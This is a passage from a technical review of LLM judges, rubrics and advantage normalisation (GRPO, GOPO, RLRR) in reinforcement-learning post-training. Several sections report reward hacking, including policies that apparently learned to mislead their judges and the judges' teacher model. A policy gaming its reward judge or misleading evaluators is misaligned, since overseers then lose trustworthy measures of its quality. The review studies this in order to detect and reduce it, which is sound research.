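Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy among the best responses is what matters. The table supports this for a policy that has moved far from its starting point, but after lighter training, errors among ordinary responses do much more damage. This fits the earlier argument that close pairs matter more as a policy improves.

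In this model, the policy still does well when the judge reverses the order of the best tenth of responses. As β decreases, the win rate rises to a little over 92%, then falls back towards 90%. Real policies can do much worse, because in the model a judge's score depends only on true quality. A real judge may also reward length or a confident tone, which a policy can increase without limit.

They then measured a judge's accuracy on strong and weak responses separately. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A smaller model checked each response against the rubric, and the score was the weighted share of criteria the response met. GPT-4.1 also supplied the gold label for each pair. The rubric scores matched this label in 66.2% of pairs from a weak base model but only 40.3% of pairs from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model.

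The rubrics may have done better than guessing despite scoring 40.3%, because a tie counted as an error. If 30% of the strong pairs tied, the rubrics were right on 58% of the others. Some of those ties may have been correct, since two strong responses can be equally good.

To improve the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues collected responses from other models and scored them with the current rubric. They gave the two highest-scoring responses to GPT-4.1, which identified the differences between them and revised the rubric, and then repeated the process. In one medical case, two strong responses had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging, which only one response mentioned.

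The table shows how each set of rubrics affected accuracy and the policies trained with it. Strong pairs for refinement came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and weaker ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The last row used a wider range of strong models. The last column is the policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B on medical prompts.

| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Accuracy, strong responses | Accuracy, weak responses | Policy win rate |
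|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One weaker pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One strong pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four strong, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The nine-point gain on strong responses could come from breaking ties alone, without any better discrimination. If the new criteria broke ties at random on 18% of pairs, half of those verdicts would be right and accuracy would rise by nine points. The policies give better evidence of improved discrimination, since their win rates rose by nearly 13 points and their scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by experts, rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

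Refinement also delayed reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score from the training judge without improving by the intended standard. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer before eventually declining too. GPT-4.1 both revised the rubrics and judged the win rates, so some of that gain may reflect its own preferences.

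### Policies trained by different judges

The researchers behind *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used their judges to train three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. They scored each policy on held-out prompts with both the judge that trained it and gpt-oss-120b, the model that had supplied the judges' gold labels. In nearly every case, the training judge's scores approached the maximum. The scores from gpt-oss-120b depended on the kind of judge:

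| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Score only, 14 billion parameters | 87.82 | Fell after an early peak |
| Score only, with rubrics, 14 billion | 89.72 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, GRPO alone, 8 billion | 85.99 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| Reasoning, distilled, about 43 tokens, 8 billion | 79.88 | Showed reward hacking |
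| Reasoning, distilled, about 200 tokens, 8 billion | 85.99 | Better, but below the long-reasoning judges |
| Reasoning, distilled then GRPO, long, 4 billion | 85.94 | Rose to a high level |
| Reasoning, distilled then GRPO, long, 8 billion | 89.34 | Rose to a high level |

Larger score-only judges delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't prevent it either. A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same difference between score-only and reasoning judges.

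Agreement on a fixed test set predicted these outcomes poorly. The score-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet the policies trained against it hacked it. The 4-billion-parameter judge with long reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone had almost identical agreement but opposite outcomes. A test set contains responses from many models, while training pushes a policy towards the particular responses that the judge overrates.

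The researchers found that the high-scoring policies in the last two rows had learned to mislead judges, so their scores are not a good sign. Distillation may have contributed. A judge trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copies some of its weaknesses too, so a policy that exploits the judge also fools gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b is less likely to share the weaknesses of a score-only judge, so the hacking becomes visible when gpt-oss-120b scores the policy.

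A developer therefore can't rely on the judge's teacher to check the policy. Human readers and tasks with checkable answers are safer. The scores rose slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 and then climbed quickly, so a sudden rise late in training is a good reason to read the policy's responses.

The study did not report how close the responses in each group were, so it does not show whether errors on near-tied responses contributed to the hacking. It did use the judge's expected score instead of a whole number, which matters when the responses in a group are nearly equal.

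### How group normalisation magnifies small differences

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt and the judge scores them 6.9, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. On another prompt, the scores are 5, 7, 7 and 9. Both groups have a mean of 7, and their standard deviations are 0.071 and 1.41. The group-normalised advantages are the same:

$$-1.41,\quad 0,\quad 0,\quad +1.41$$

Multiplying every gap in a group by the same number does not change these advantages. GRPO therefore reinforces the response scored 7.1 as strongly as the one scored 9, even though the gap for the 7.1 may be only noise in the judge's scores.

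The problem grows as the policy's responses become more alike. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality within a group and *s* the standard deviation of the judge's errors. If the two are independent, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality is:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

The table assumes errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 points on the judge's scale. Its last two columns give the typical size of an advantage in a large group, with and without division by the group's standard deviation.

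| Spread of true quality (τ) | Share of variance that is real | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

When GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a group of equally good responses influences the policy as much as a group with large differences. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so the same group has about a quarter of the influence. The noise in the rewards remains, but groups with real differences outweigh it.

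Noise from a judge that samples its reasoning partly averages out over many prompts, but a scalar reward model's errors tend to repeat across prompts. If the model scores one phrase slightly higher than the alternatives, every near-tied group pushes the policy towards that phrase as strongly as if the score gap were large.

Rounding the scores would remove the first group's advantages, since all four scores become 7. But it can also turn a small difference into a full point when scores fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Scores of 7.4, 7.4, 7.4 and 7.6 round to 7, 7, 7 and 8, and the last response gets an advantage of +1.73 for a gap of 0.2. The discrete levels that Viswanathan and colleagues propose would have the same weakness if equally good responses fell on both sides of a boundary.

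A gentler option is to divide by the group's standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a minimum of 0.5, the advantages in the first group shrink to ±0.2 while those in the second stay at ±1.41. A developer could set the minimum by scoring the same responses several times and measuring how much the scores vary, although this would not detect a judge's consistent biases. The studies covered here did not test such a minimum.

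### Replacing scores with ranks

Two recent methods discard the size of the gaps altogether. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their rankings are more trustworthy than the distances between their scores. Their method sorts the *G* responses in a group by score and gives the response with rank ρ this advantage:

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(\rho - 1)}{G - 1}$$

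GOPO always gives the best response an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, with the others evenly spaced between them. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method, RLRR. For tasks without checkable answers, RLRR converts ranks to evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0 before calculating the group advantage. If that calculation divides by the standard deviation, the resulting advantages are GOPO's multiplied by a constant.

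Ranks protect training from extreme scores. The table shows a group with three nearly equal responses and one very bad one.

| Score | GRPO | GOPO | RLRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.10 | +0.58 | +2.00 | +1.34 |
| 7.09 | +0.58 | +0.67 | +0.45 |
| 7.08 | +0.57 | −0.67 | −0.45 |
| 2.00 | −1.73 | −2.00 | −1.34 |

GRPO treats the three good responses almost identically and makes the bad one less likely. Both rank methods also push the policy away from the response that scored 7.08, which is within 0.02 points of the best. Choi and colleagues describe this as amplifying small but reliable differences. However, the differences between near-tied responses are often unreliable, and ranking the responses doesn't make them more reliable.

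GOPO did well in experiments that didn't separate near-tied groups from others. GPT-5 compared summaries of posts from Qwen3-8B trained with GOPO with those from a GRPO policy at the same training step. GOPO won 52% to 61% of the comparisons, depending on the step and the sampling temperature. In general chat, it won 46% to 59%.

GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the steps. That reward comes from the reward model used in training, so a faster rise could also mean faster reward hacking. With GPT-5 as the judge, those earlier GOPO policies roughly tied with the final GRPO ones.

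GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's, with a typical size of 1.31 compared with 1.00 for groups of eight responses. Choi and colleagues report that the policy drifts from its starting point faster under GOPO. Comparing the two methods at the same training step therefore doesn't separate the gain due to ranking from the gain due to larger updates.

Niu and colleagues report that converting two reward models' scores to ranks improved writing in most of the domains they tested. They also trained a reward model that reads several responses together and ranks them. This could help with close responses, because the model can compare them directly instead of scoring each one alone.

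For tasks with checkable answers, RLRR adds a small bonus for rank to the reward for a correct answer, so that it can learn from unanimous groups, which give GRPO no signal. But normalisation scales this small bonus up. If four responses are all correct, their advantages before any correction are +1.23, +0.63, −0.51 and −1.35, whether the bonus is worth at most 0.1 or 0.001. RLRR therefore limits the penalty on correct responses, and the effect then depends on where the developer sets the limit.

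It also ranks shorter correct answers above much longer ones before using the reward model's preference. This is a reasonable way to settle a true tie if the developer wants brevity, but a poor one if the longer answer contains a useful check that the shorter one leaves out.

A pairwise judge can produce the same even spacing without anyone choosing a rank method. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used a pairwise judge and set each response's reward to the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. If the judge's verdicts are consistent with a single order, eight responses earn 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, however close they are in quality. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts would preserve the size of the differences only if those probabilities stay near 50% for close pairs. If the judge gives 99% to a response that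 is barely better, the rewards are almost the same as with verdicts.

Allowing ties fixes this more directly. If a tie counts as half a win, eight equally good responses all earn 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from them, as it should. Rank methods can do the same by giving tied responses their average rank. Four tied responses would each have rank 2.5, and GOPO's formula gives that rank an advantage of zero. The developer still has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.
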